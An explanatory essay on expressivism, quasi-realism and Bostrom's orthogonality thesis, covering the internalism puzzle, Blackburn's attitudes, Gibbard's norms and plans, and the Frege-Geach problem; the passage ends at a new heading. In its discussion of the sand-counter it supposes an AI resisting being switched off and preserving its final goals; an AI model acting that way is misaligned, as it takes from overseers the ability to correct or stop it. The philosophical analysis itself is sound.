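# Expressivism, quasi-realism and the orthogonality thesis

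## The puzzle about moral judgment and the claim that any goal can go with any intelligence

Expressivism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that a person who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude, or her acceptance of norms that forbid the act, rather than describing a moral fact. Blackburn's quasi-realism aims to show that someone who accepts this account may still speak of moral truth, error and knowledge.

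The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), while discussing what advanced artificial agents might want. The thesis is, roughly, that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its ultimate goals. Whether that is right depends partly on how moral judgment relates to motivation. If understanding morality well enough would make anyone want what it requires, then a highly intelligent agent with deeply immoral goals might be impossible. Metaethicists debated the relation between moral judgment and motivation long before anyone applied the question to machines, and expressivism is one of the standard answers to a puzzle about it.

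### Three claims that cannot all be true

Take a person who sincerely judges, "I ought to keep this promise." Three claims about her look right when considered singly.

Cognitivism is the view that a moral judgment, such as a woman's judgment that she ought to keep a promise, is a belief, a state that represents things as being a certain way. This view explains why she can wonder whether she is right and why a friend can contradict her. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment necessarily has some motivation to act on it, though other motives may outweigh it. If she said that she ought to keep the promise and then broke it without any reluctance, her friends would suspect that she had never meant it. Humean psychology, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is the view that beliefs alone cannot motivate and that no belief necessarily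 brings a desire with it. For example, the belief that rain is coming may send one person indoors to stay dry and another outside to watch, because they want different things.

Together the three claims yield a contradiction:

1. The judgment "I ought to keep this promise" is a belief (cognitivism).
2. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely makes that judgment has some motivation to keep the promise (internalism).
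3. So, necessarily, anyone who holds that belief has some motivation to keep the promise (from 1 and 2).
4. Beliefs alone cannot motivate, so anyone with a motivation to keep the promise has a desire that favours keeping it (the first half of Humean psychology).
5. So, necessarily, anyone who holds that belief has such a desire (from 3 and 4).
6. No belief necessarily brings a desire with it (the second half of Humean psychology).
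7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other.

The argument depends on the word "necessarily". If internalists claimed only that people who think they ought to keep a promise usually want to keep it, a Humean could agree. Humeans accept that a belief and a desire can often occur together, and these two do partly because parents teach their children to want to keep their promises.

Philosophers have responded by rejecting one of the three claims. Externalists reject internalism. They hold that a person can sincerely judge that she ought to keep the promise and have no motivation to do so, because the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Anti-Humeans reject Humean psychology and hold that some beliefs, including moral ones, motivate by themselves or produce a desire that does. Expressivists reject cognitivism and keep the other two claims. On their account,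 the judgment is an attitude or an acceptance of norms, which can motivate her without help from a belief.

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants as two independent dimensions. An agent at nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include artificial minds whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to maximize the number of paperclips that will ever exist within their reach.

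By "intelligence", Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, also called instrumental intelligence, which he explains as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He states the orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality without qualification because some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding. To show the difference, he borrows Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks readers to grant only that the man need not be unintelligent.

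The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) objects that this is "a dubious definitional game", and argues that skill at prediction and planning would make the indifference impossible to sustain. That does not seem to follow. On Monday the man can predict exactly how much Tuesday will hurt, plan the rest of his week flawlessly, and still not care, because forecasting pain accurately does not make him concerned about it. If he is making a mistake, it is not in his predictions or his planning.

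The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. A goal may also have to connect with an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's goal, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper defending the thesis, concedes at the start that it is false "taken literally" and adds stranger cases. One is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it might have been (a Gödel statement is a sentence that a given formal system cannot prove). Another is an agent whose goal is so complicated that each check on its progress takes five years. The draft therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent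 agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

These exceptions concern memory, processing and self-reference. None of them excludes a goal for being wicked or pointless, so a critic who hopes that intelligence will protect us from bad goals needs a different kind of exception.

### Support from Hume, and three ways to do without it

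*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* sets out one argument, based on moral beliefs, for an exception to the orthogonality thesis. Its premises are that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones; that an agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them; and that accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals. The conclusion is that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that there are some final goals it cannot have.

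Humean psychology blocks the middle step. If no belief necessarily brings a desire with it, an agent could believe every moral truth and still go on counting grains of sand. Bostrom therefore says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume. He denies that it presupposes Hume, since Hume's theory only removes an objection, and he thinks the objection might fail for other reasons. He describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

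**Overriding desires.** An agent might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* replies that moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, should motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives a decisive reason to act. But internalism as defined above requires only some motivation, and a person can have some motivation to keep a promise and still break it. It seems a more serious worry that an agent whose moral beliefs always motivate it a little has some moral motivation, however much stronger its desire for paperclips is. Appealing to overriding desires therefore helps defend the claim that an intelligent agent might *do* more or less anything, but it is a weaker defense of the claim that such an agent might have paperclips as its only final goal.

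Perhaps an agent could have any level of intelligence and never acquire the moral beliefs that would motivate it. According to the blog post, this is puzzling because means-ends reasoning surely includes a capacity to form accurate beliefs about the world. It does, but the beliefs an agent needs are about matters such as what will produce paperclips, and whether it would also form beliefs about right and wrong is a separate question. Bostrom allows that fully understanding moral facts might require a faculty that an instrumentally flawless agent lacks.

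**A mind without beliefs or desires.** A highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. Claims about what beliefs can do would then not apply to it. Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis would still hold if one could build such a system to pursue any final goal. As the blog post points out, that condition is close to the thesis itself, so the argument adds little for anyone who does not already accept the thesis.

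### Possible, buildable, likely

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind. They may mean that a highly intelligent agent with a given strange goal is possible, that someone could actually build one, or that the agents people do build are likely to have such goals.

Bostrom's wording concerns possibility. In a footnote he says that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that it does not follow that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The best-known formal illustration is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which *General purpose intelligence* uses as its starting point. AIXI works with any utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) it is given, so at this level of abstraction the thesis looks trivially true. But no computer could run AIXI, and its computable relatives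 need absurd amounts of computing power. To extend the thesis to agents that could run in our world, the draft uses a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like agent uses its vast resources to design a smaller, real-world agent with the same goal. If the design succeeds, the smaller agent can exist. A sceptic who does not accept that it would succeed must say that for some goal no efficient real-world algorithm is possible, so that even a society with a million years and huge resources would fail to find one.

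Whether people could build such agents is a separate question, and the same draft distinguishes two ways of denying that they could. According to "incompleteness", there are some goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. According to "convergence", all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence is harder to believe, since it would have to hold even if designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. The draft notes that this argument has less force against incompleteness.

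Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning other things about the world may depend on each other. If so, highly intelligent systems might acquire moral abilities by default. Some would conclude that a superintelligence would very probably have decent goals. Dung observes that even this conclusion is strictly compatible with Bostrom's thesis, though it goes against its spirit and would weaken the case for worrying about AI.

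Internalism and Humean psychology are both about what must or need not accompany a judgment, so they bear more directly on whether an intelligent agent could lack moral goals than on how likely such an agent is. If they showed that such an agent is impossible, nobody could build one and the question of likelihood would be settled, but showing that one is possible would leave its likelihood entirely open.

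### How strong internalism has to be

The puzzle uses the strong version of internalism, which allows no exceptions. The standard difficulty for this version is the amoralist, a person who knows a great deal about morality and says "I ought to keep this promise" but has no motivation to keep it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists can accept that such people exist but, as Dung explains, they deny that these people are making genuine moral judgments. The amoralist may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call obligatory, or may not have full command of the word. On this reading, strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment and does not predict how moral expertise affects people.

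Many internalists hold a weaker view, called conditional internalism. On this view, necessarily, if a person sincerely judges that she ought to keep the promise and meets a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, she has some motivation to keep it. The unmoved professor can then be sincere but not meet the condition.

If the condition is psychological normality, and a normal person already wants, among other things, to do what is right, then step 3 of the derivation no longer follows. The belief brings motivation only in people who already have that desire, which a Humean can accept. If the condition is practical rationality, the conflict returns for anyone who thinks that reason alone can require a desire.

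It also changes what critics of the orthogonality thesis can hope for. A superintelligence need not be psychologically normal, and instrumental intelligence in Bostrom's sense may fall well short of what philosophers call practical rationality. Dung points out that a superintelligence might fail various versions of the condition, but he grants his opponents the strong version for the sake of argument.

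### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers in late 2020. The table shows the share of respondents to each question who accepted or leaned toward a view. Moral realism is roughly the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The figures for philosophers in general come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and the figures for metaethics specialists are as Dung reports them.

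| View | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.07% | 1,719 philosophers of all specialisms |
| Cognitivism | 69.25% | 1,636 philosophers of all specialisms |
| Motivational internalism | 41.01% | 1,429 philosophers of all specialisms |
| Expressivism | 10.64% | 1,024 philosophers of all specialisms |
| Moral realism | 65.35% | Metaethicists only |
| Motivational internalism | 41.18% | Metaethicists only |

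Internalism divides the profession almost evenly, with externalism at 39.33% among all respondents and 44.80% among metaethicists. The question did not separate strong from conditional internalism, which may be one reason why, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 6.30% of those answering called it too unclear and another 11.69% were undecided. Opinion has also moved. Among departments comparable with those in the 2009 survey, internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63% and externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%. (These shares are lower partly because they count people who skipped the question or did not know the issue.)

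Expressivism is a minority view by any of these measures. The figure for expressivism comes from a question with five named options, which only a sixth of participants received by default and the rest could choose to answer. On the broader question about moral judgment, 20.72% favoured non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism.

Expressivists are a small group, but their position matters for the orthogonality thesis. They accept Humean psychology, from which Bostrom draws support, so they seem like his allies. But they also accept internalism, the claim his critics would most like to use, and the quasi-realists among them want to speak of moral knowledge, which is where those critics' argument starts. Is expressivism compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal? And does quasi-realism, by entitling expressivists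 to speak of moral truth and knowledge, let critics of the thesis connect what a system knows to what it wants?

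## Moral judgment as attitude and as acceptance of norms

Expressivists agree that the judgment "I ought to keep this promise" is not a belief, but they disagree about what it is. Blackburn takes it to be an attitude, in the same family as liking, disgust and anger. Gibbard first took it to be the acceptance of norms, and later something close to a plan. The disagreement matters for an agent like Bostrom's sand-counter, because an agent could have one of these states without the others, and some of them motivate action more reliably than others.

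*Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard 2007) retells an argument for looking beyond belief from G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher. Two people could agree on everything empirical science can establish and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong may know all the facts of nature, understand the concepts and make no mistake in logic. Moore concluded that the two disagree about a property outside the natural world, while expressivists think they disagree about what to want.

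### Blackburn's attitudes

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn describes a moral sensibility as a function that takes beliefs as input and gives attitudes as output. Suppose a nurse tells a dying man that his estranged son is on the way, knowing that he is not. Two colleagues hear about it and agree on every detail, including what she said, why she said it and how much it comforted him. One admires her and the other is appalled. Since they have the same beliefs about the case but different attitudes, on Blackburn's account the moral difference between them lies in their sensibilities.

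The appalled colleague may say, "That was wrong." She is expressing her attitude, not reporting it, much as a person who applauds expresses admiration without stating that she admires anyone. If she were reporting her attitude, her sentence would be true as long as she was appalled, and the colleague who admires the nurse could agree with it. Expressivists reject speaker subjectivism, the view that moral sentences report the speaker's attitudes.

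In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn warns against taking talk of inputs and outputs to describe a machine that converts facts into feelings. Part of having a good sensibility is having learned which features of a situation call for a response and which to ignore. Both of the nurse's colleagues know that the patient trusted her and that the lie comforted him, but one dwells on the trust and the other on the comfort.

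Disliking coriander is also an attitude, so Blackburn needs a way to distinguish moral attitudes from others. He arranges attitudes on a staircase. Suppose a man sees his neighbour kick a dog. On the bottom step, he simply dislikes the sight, as he might dislike a colour. One step up, he is angry at the neighbour or avoids him. The higher steps concern how he responds to other people's reactions. His anger stays private if a friend tells him the dog is none of his business and he accepts this. If he welcomes the anger of others and encourages more people to share it, he is treating the kick as a matter of public concern. Higher still, he is hostile to people who feel no anger. At the top, he is hostile even to people who are angry themselves but tolerate those who are not.

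On Blackburn's account, an attitude becomes more like a moral judgment as the person who has it demands more of others. He identifies no single step in this progression where morality begins, and no step adds a belief about moral facts.

Blackburn's staircase may count too many attitudes as moral. A football supporter might despise everyone who fails to support his team, along with everyone who tolerates such people, and most of us would more readily call him a fanatic than a moralist. Blackburn could reply that the man is treating loyalty to the team as a duty, however absurdly. That seems right if the man would also feel guilty when his own loyalty lapsed, but less convincing if he would only feel embarrassed. So the kind of emotion probably matters as well as its place on the staircase, and Blackburn discusses guilt, shame and disgust in the same book.

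Blackburn also distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish she did not. Someone who values honesty wants to keep caring about it and would be pained to find her concern fading. This distinction is part of a general account of human motivation that includes morality. Miguens (2002), in *Blackburn e Hume, razão e paixões*, calls Blackburn a neo-Humean and connects his account with the sentimentalist tradition of Hume and Adam Smith.

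### Why premises do not move anyone

A cognitivist could accept everything on the staircase and still say that the man first believes that kicking dogs is wrong, and that this belief produces the anger and the demands. Blackburn makes an argument that bears on this view in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995), where he adapts a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 and that the essay *Created Already In Motion* retells.

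In Carroll's dialogue, Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, that the two sides of a certain triangle are equal. The Tortoise accepts premise A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B, that the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. But it does not accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept this as premise C. It does, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks it to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. The Tortoise lacks a tendency to draw conclusions from its premises, and Achilles cannot supply that tendency by adding more premises.

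Blackburn asks a parallel question about the will, namely whether fact and reason together control what a person does. Suppose a woman has promised to drive a friend to hospital and accepts whatever Achilles puts to her.

1. She accepts the facts. She made the promise and her friend is waiting. She stays in her chair.
2. She accepts the principle that people ought to keep promises like this one. She stays in her chair.
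3. She accepts that anyone who accepts the facts and the principle must get up, or else be irrational. She agrees that she is being irrational, and stays in her chair.

Achilles can keep adding things, but each one only gives the Tortoise something more to accept. To get up, she needs something of a different kind. Blackburn calls it a "brute extra" and thinks fact and reason do not control it. For a Humean, it is a concern, such as caring about her friend or about keeping her word.

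One objection to the second step is that a woman who feels no inclination to get up has not really accepted that she ought to. Expressivists can welcome this objection, because a state that always moves whoever is in it looks more like an attitude than a belief. An anti-Humean will answer that it is a special sort of belief, and the tortoise argument does not refute this answer by itself. Carroll's dialogue shows that reasoning requires a disposition to infer, yet few people conclude that logic depends on our passions. The usual view is that a reasonable thinker has this disposition. An anti-Humean can likewise say that a reasonable agent has a disposition to act on the principles she accepts. Blackburn's argument therefore gives good grounds for thinking that the extra element needed for action is not a premise, but weaker grounds for thinking that it is a passion rather than part of practical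 reason.

Prediction and planning require a disposition to draw conclusions from premises, but not a disposition to act on moral principles. This difference bears on Bostrom's thesis, because a creature could accept moral principles, never act on them, and still be excellent at predicting and planning.

The same argument applies to means and ends. A man who wants to reach the station, and knows that only the next bus will get him there, can accept the principle "whoever wants the end must take the means" and still not board the bus. In *A Majestade da Razão*, the Portuguese version of his essay "The Majesty of Reason", Blackburn (2013) discusses the apparently inescapable authority of means-ends reasoning, which makes it look glaringly irrational to intend an end but fail to take the means. If the tortoise argument is sound, any agent that acts for ends already has some tendency to take the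 means to them, and it cannot have acquired this tendency just by accepting a principle about means. As the title of *Created Already In Motion* suggests, a mind must already be disposed to act before an argument can influence what it does.

### Gibbard's norms for guilt and anger

Blackburn's higher steps are largely feelings about other people's feelings. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard explains more exactly how such feelings contribute to the meaning of moral words.

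Gibbard starts with the word "rational", which he applies to whatever it makes sense to do, believe or feel. On his account, to call something rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. A norm in this sense is a rule that can be stated as an imperative, such as "Keep your promises even when it is inconvenient." Sinnott-Armstrong, who was a critic at a session on Gibbard's book, identifies this analysis in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* as the book's central claim and the one that connects its other parts.

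Gibbard then explains moral wrongness in terms of rational feelings. Someone says, "It was wrong of her to break that promise." Roughly, the analysis has two steps:

1. Her act was wrong if and only if it makes sense for her to feel guilty about it and for other people to be angry with her.
2. To say that guilt and anger make sense here is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit them.

The speaker accepts norms for feeling guilt and anger about broken promises, and her sentence expresses this acceptance. She does not assert that she accepts the norms, or that her society does.

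The rough version needs a correction for excuses. A man half mad with grief may do something wrong, although it would make no sense to be angry with him. Gibbard therefore says that an act is wrong if it breaks standards of conduct that meet this condition: if someone in a normal frame of mind broke them because he did not care enough about keeping to them, it would make sense for him to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him.

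This account has the advantage of separating wrong acts from merely foolish ones. A woman who locks herself out for the third time in a week has done something that makes no sense, but nobody has grounds to resent her. A standard worry is that the account is circular, because if guilt is the feeling that one has done wrong, we cannot use guilt to explain what "wrong" means. Gibbard answers that we can identify guilt and anger by their causes and by the actions they prompt, without first mentioning wrongness. Anger, for instance, makes people want to punish. It is harder to say whether guilt has an equally clear profile, since people who feel guilty may apologize, hide or try to make amends.

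If Gibbard is right, moral judgment in the narrow sense depends on particular emotions. Creatures with no capacity for guilt or anger, and no use for norms about those emotions, might still think about what it makes sense to do, but they would not judge anything morally wrong.

### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

People often act against norms they accept. Gibbard uses the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to argue that people sometimes do this because of another norm.

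In the early 1960s Milgram advertised in the New Haven newspapers for participants in what was officially a study of learning and memory. Each participant was told to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and raising the voltage each time to a maximum of 450. The labels on the switches ran from "slight shock" to "XXX". The man was an actor, and the only real shock was a 45-volt sample given to the participant at the start, as *Obedience to Authority* explains. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and protesting.

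A participant may say that this has to stop and then press the next switch. On Gibbard's reading, he accepts norms that forbid hurting the man, and he accepts that they outweigh any norm of cooperation in this situation. But he is also in the grip of norms of politeness and of doing one's part, which he has absorbed and normally follows without harming anyone. These norms keep guiding what he does even though he does not accept that they should prevail here. This explains his behavior without assuming that he is insincere or simply afraid.

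Some details of the experiment fit this reading. According to W. W. Norton, a sense of fair play helped keep participants going, because they had agreed to take part and had already been paid, so they felt they had to keep their side of the bargain. The money itself can hardly have compelled them. As Pigden and Gillet point out in *Milgram, Method and Morality*, it was $4 plus 50 cents for carfare, a sum most of the men could have handed back without a qualm.

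But the same details allow a different explanation. Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception*, discusses a "normative approach", on which participants did not submit to authority but followed explicit rules for which they had earlier seen a justification. If so, some of them may have accepted a norm of finishing the experiment, and their trouble was a conflict between two norms they accepted. Künstler finds the approach ambiguous and imprecise in its current form. The participants probably differed from one another. Gibbard's account requires only that some people are sometimes in the state he describes, and more ordinary cases suggest that they are. For example, a guest who has decided that he has every right to leave a bad party at ten may still be there at midnight because he is unable to interrupt his host.

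The distinction also applies to animals. As Jonathan Birch explains in an abstract for the conference *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Gibbard thinks that only humans accept norms, because acceptance depends on language, but that both humans and animals such as dogs can be in the grip of norms. Birch argues that being in the grip of a norm covers a wide range of cases, from bare tendencies to act in a certain way to much more sophisticated mechanisms that guide action without the agent's awareness. If he is right, a dog that holds back from another dog's food and a polite guest who cannot leave may have little in common.

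### What accepting norms is for

If norms can guide behaviour without anyone accepting them, Gibbard needs to explain why humans can also accept them. He argues that acceptance lets people coordinate by talking. People who want the same thing will fight over it if each expects to get it, but they can avoid the fight by agreeing on who should have it. Language lets them reach this agreement in advance, by discussing situations that none of them is in.

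In an example of Gibbard's, someone else takes a piece of cake he had hoped to have, and he feels a flash of resentment. He then reasons that the other person had as much right to the cake as he did, and the resentment may fade. If it does not and he complains, the others may correct him. If he still resents the cake-eater, he is likely to act in ways that damage his standing with the group and, in the long run, his reproductive prospects. Gibbard suggests that over many generations such pressures favoured people whose feelings respond to discussion.

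In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, this story shapes Gibbard's account of accepting a norm. A person who accepts a norm tends to let it govern what she does and feels. She also tends to avow it in free discussion, where others press her to take consistent positions (what consistency means for states that are not beliefs is a separate problem). Milgram's participant can therefore accept a norm that he is breaking. If he discussed it with no experimenter in the room, he would say that one must not shock an innocent man, and he would stand by it.

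Gibbard fairly calls his two main claims about our species "speculation", since nobody has shown that norm acceptance evolved for this purpose. He also discusses psychological work that seems to count against him. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, holds that people mostly jump to moral conclusions through emotional intuitions, then reason like lawyers to defend them. Haidt allows that reasoning is sometimes effective, for instance when people have time, want to be accurate and have no earlier judgment to defend.

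If Haidt is right, a person's own reasoning does less to calm his resentment than the cake story suggests. But in the story, the others at the table also correct him, and they have no stake in his verdict. People who each argue like lawyers could still arrive at shared norms if they listen to one another a little.

### From norms to plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced the acceptance of norms with planning. He now held that to think about what one ought to do is to think about what to do. Someone who judges that fleeing is the thing to do thereby decides to flee. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) still describes his view as a form of expressivism and still declines to define normative words in naturalistic terms. The earlier view keeps some value, since a person can build a system of norms out of plans for many situations. But everyone who acts already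 understands planning, whereas norm acceptance was a special state that Gibbard had to introduce with a psychological hypothesis.

Most judgments about what people ought to do are not about the speaker's own next step, and Gibbard treats them as plans for contingencies, including ones that will never arise. On his view, a historian who thinks that Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon is planning what to do in Caesar's position, with his army and his enemies. She will never need the plan, but people often rehearse hypothetical decisions, and doing so prepares them for decisions they do face.

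The Berkeley lectures develop the account further. The review *Reconciling Our Aims* notes that the first lecture largely restates ideas from the 2003 book and finds them nearly all true. Ties pose one difficulty. Suppose two trains would both get the woman to her friend on time, and she decides to take the earlier one. She does not think she ought to take it, since the later train would have been fine. So deciding to do something cannot be the same as judging that one ought to do it.

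The objection extends beyond this case. "Ought" seems easy to define in terms of "okay", since a person ought to do something when it is okay to do it and not okay to leave it undone. If plans cannot explain "okay", perhaps being okay is a property of acts that we discover, and the expressivist has the explanation backwards.

Gibbard replies by dividing decisions into two stages. First a person forms preferences, which he also calls valences. Then, if several options tie for most preferred, she just picks one. Normative thinking belongs to the first stage. To believe that the later train is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it, and the woman can do that and still take the earlier train. Gibbard can therefore explain what it is to believe an act is okay without treating okayness as a property that anyone discovers.

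Gibbard holds that to think an act wrong is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. He treats this judgment as something like a plan to have those feelings in such circumstances. He admits that this sounds artificial, because people do not choose to feel resentment the way they choose a train. He replies that feelings respond somewhat to judgments about whether they are warranted, as his own did over the cake, so the judgment works much as a plan would. At the suggestion of the philosopher Howard Nye, he has also added another feeling to the account, a guilt-tinged aversion to doing something one is only contemplating.

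### How closely judgment and motivation go together

Gibbard's 2003 account seems to connect judgment and action more tightly than his earlier one or Blackburn's. If judging that I ought to get out of bed is deciding to get up, then I cannot make the judgment and lack all motivation to get up. Critics object that this often happens on winter mornings. Gibbard answers, in outline, that part of such a person plans to get up and part plans to stay in bed, and that only the first part thinks he ought to get up. This describes some cases well, but it is less convincing for someone so depressed that no part of him seems to be planning anything, though he still says, and appears to believe, that he ought to get up.

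For moral judgments, the connection is looser even on the later account. Planning to feel a guilt-tinged aversion to lying is planning to be against lying in a certain way, and Gibbard leaves open whether someone with that plan must always also plan, all things considered, not to lie. A man might judge it wrong to lie for his brother and decide to lie for him anyway. Planning to have a feeling is also different from having it, so the man's aversion may not appear, just as Gibbard's resentment might not have faded.

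In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn grants that some people know what is right and are unmoved by it, or are drawn to an act because it is wrong. But he thinks these cases depend on moral judgment normally motivating people. Satan can take evil as his good only because calling something evil is normally a way of being against it. This view is closer to conditional internalism than to strong internalism. In Gibbard's 1990 book, too, a person can accept a norm and fail to act on it, because the grip of another norm can overcome that acceptance.

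The accounts also differ about what these states do. Both philosophers think morality helps people live together, but Blackburn's attitudes can do this through anger, approval and pressure, with little argument, while Gibbard's norm acceptance exists for the sake of discussion. Plans are useful even to someone alone, since a castaway would still need to settle what to do tomorrow. So on the 2003 account, a solitary creature could think about what it ought to do, and only the moral part of its thinking would depend on feelings suited to social life.

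### Having a goal without making a judgment

A dog that chases squirrels wants to catch them, probably for no further reason. It has not concluded that squirrels are worth chasing or that dogs that ignore them deserve contempt. Gibbard observes that most organisms do not, in any full sense, ask what to do and accept or reject answers. Humans often don't either, because they act from habit or emotion.

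Bostrom's sand-counter is far more intelligent than a dog, but that does not make its goal a moral judgment. On Blackburn's staircase, a final goal of counting sand could sit on the bottom step. The sand-counter might oppose anyone who tried to switch it off, but it could do so as it would build a wall against the tide, without hostility toward people who do not care about sand. Still, it is set to resist losing its concern, as Blackburn says people are with their values, such as honesty. Bostrom argues that most agents would try to preserve their final goals because, for example, an agent that stopped caring about sand would count less of it. But valuing something does not always involve moralizing, and in his summary of *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn treats our ethical nature as only one of the elements that give us things to care about.

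The 1990 version of Gibbard's account puts the sand-counter even further from moral judgment. The sand-counter might use words like "ought" fluently to get people to bring it buckets. But it would accept a norm only if the norm tended to govern what it did and it would stand by that norm in open discussion. Pursuing a goal requires neither, nor does it require being in the grip of a norm, unless one calls every tendency to act a norm.

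On the 2003 account the gap is much narrower. Gibbard says that beings who think and reason about what to do answer questions of ought "at least implicitly" when they settle on what to do. The sand-counter compares ways of counting and settles on one. If this is planning in Gibbard's sense, the sand-counter implicitly judges that it ought to count sand in that way. If a real normative judgment must also cover other agents, the sand-counter could easily form plans for their situations too. Its plan for being Caesar at the Rubicon might be to count the sand on the riverbank. It seems better to grant that on this account a sophisticated enough planner makes judgments about what to do, but to insist that they are not yet moral judgments. To think an act morally wrong, it would also need something like plans for guilt and resentment.

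Whether the sand-counter plans in this sense is partly a matter of interpretation. Gibbard separates the scientific description of what goes on in a creature from the further step of interpreting some of it as beliefs or plans that others can agree or disagree with. A tourist on the beach may object to what the sand-counter does, but to disagree with it, she has to interpret its states as an answer to a question she is also asking.

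Conversely, a moral judgment need not come with a matching final goal. A man may visit his aunt because he accepts that he ought to, without wanting to see her for its own sake. Internalism implies that someone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, but not that someone who is motivated to do something has judged that she ought to. So a critic who uses internalism to argue that an intelligent agent must have decent goals must first show that the agent makes moral judgments.

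## What consistency demands of attitudes, and which goals survive it

A critic of Bostrom's thesis could grant that the sand-counter need not make any moral judgments, but argue that consistency limits its goals. Good reasoners avoid contradicting themselves, and perhaps no fully consistent agent could want only to count sand, or to torture people for fun. Whether this is true depends on what makes attitudes and plans consistent. Cognitivists can say that two moral judgments are inconsistent when they cannot both be true. Expressivists do not think moral judgments are beliefs, so they have to explain inconsistency another way, and critics have argued since the 1960s that they cannot.

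### Disapproval inside an "if"

Suppose a mother reasons as follows:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

When she says the first sentence, she expresses disapproval of lying. But even a con man who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept the second sentence, and he expresses no disapproval of lying when he says it.

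Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised an objection based on cases like this. It is called the Frege-Geach problem because Geach credited the logician Gottlob Frege with distinguishing the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. If "wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval that sentence 1 expresses, it seems to mean something else in sentence 2, which people can say without disapproving of anything. The mother's argument would then be like this one: "Tom is by the bank. If Tom is by the bank, he can cash a cheque. So he can cash a cheque." That argument fails if the bank Tom is by is a riverbank. But the mother's argument is clearly good, so "wrong" must mean the same thing throughout.

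Schroeder (2008) says in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that nearly every later reply follows one R. M. Hare gave in 1970. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "this is green", but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. "Not" turns the conditions under which the shorter sentence is true into conditions for the longer one. An expressivist can likewise hold that "if" takes the states of mind that two sentences would express on their own and yields a further state. The con man can be in this further state without disapproving of lying.

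Hare's reply answers the charge that "wrong" changes its meaning, but expressivists still have to identify the further state and show that it has the right logical properties. Schroeder points out that one could assign to every sentence containing "not" the act of promising to marry before July, but this would be useless as an account of "not". Expressivists must explain why accepting sentences 1 and 2 commits someone to sentence 3.

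Some philosophers hoped to get this from minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true says no more than the sentence itself. If "lying is wrong" can be true in this sense, perhaps it can appear in valid arguments like any other sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* retells an example by Jamie Dreier that makes this doubtful. Imagine that people say "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, and a theorist could write down rules for reasoning with it. But Dreier suspects that we would not know what "If Bob is hiyo, there is a dingo about" means. An expressivist who tells us only what people do when they call something wrong, and then adds minimal truth, seems to leave sentence 2 equally unexplained.

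### Blackburn's fractured sensibility

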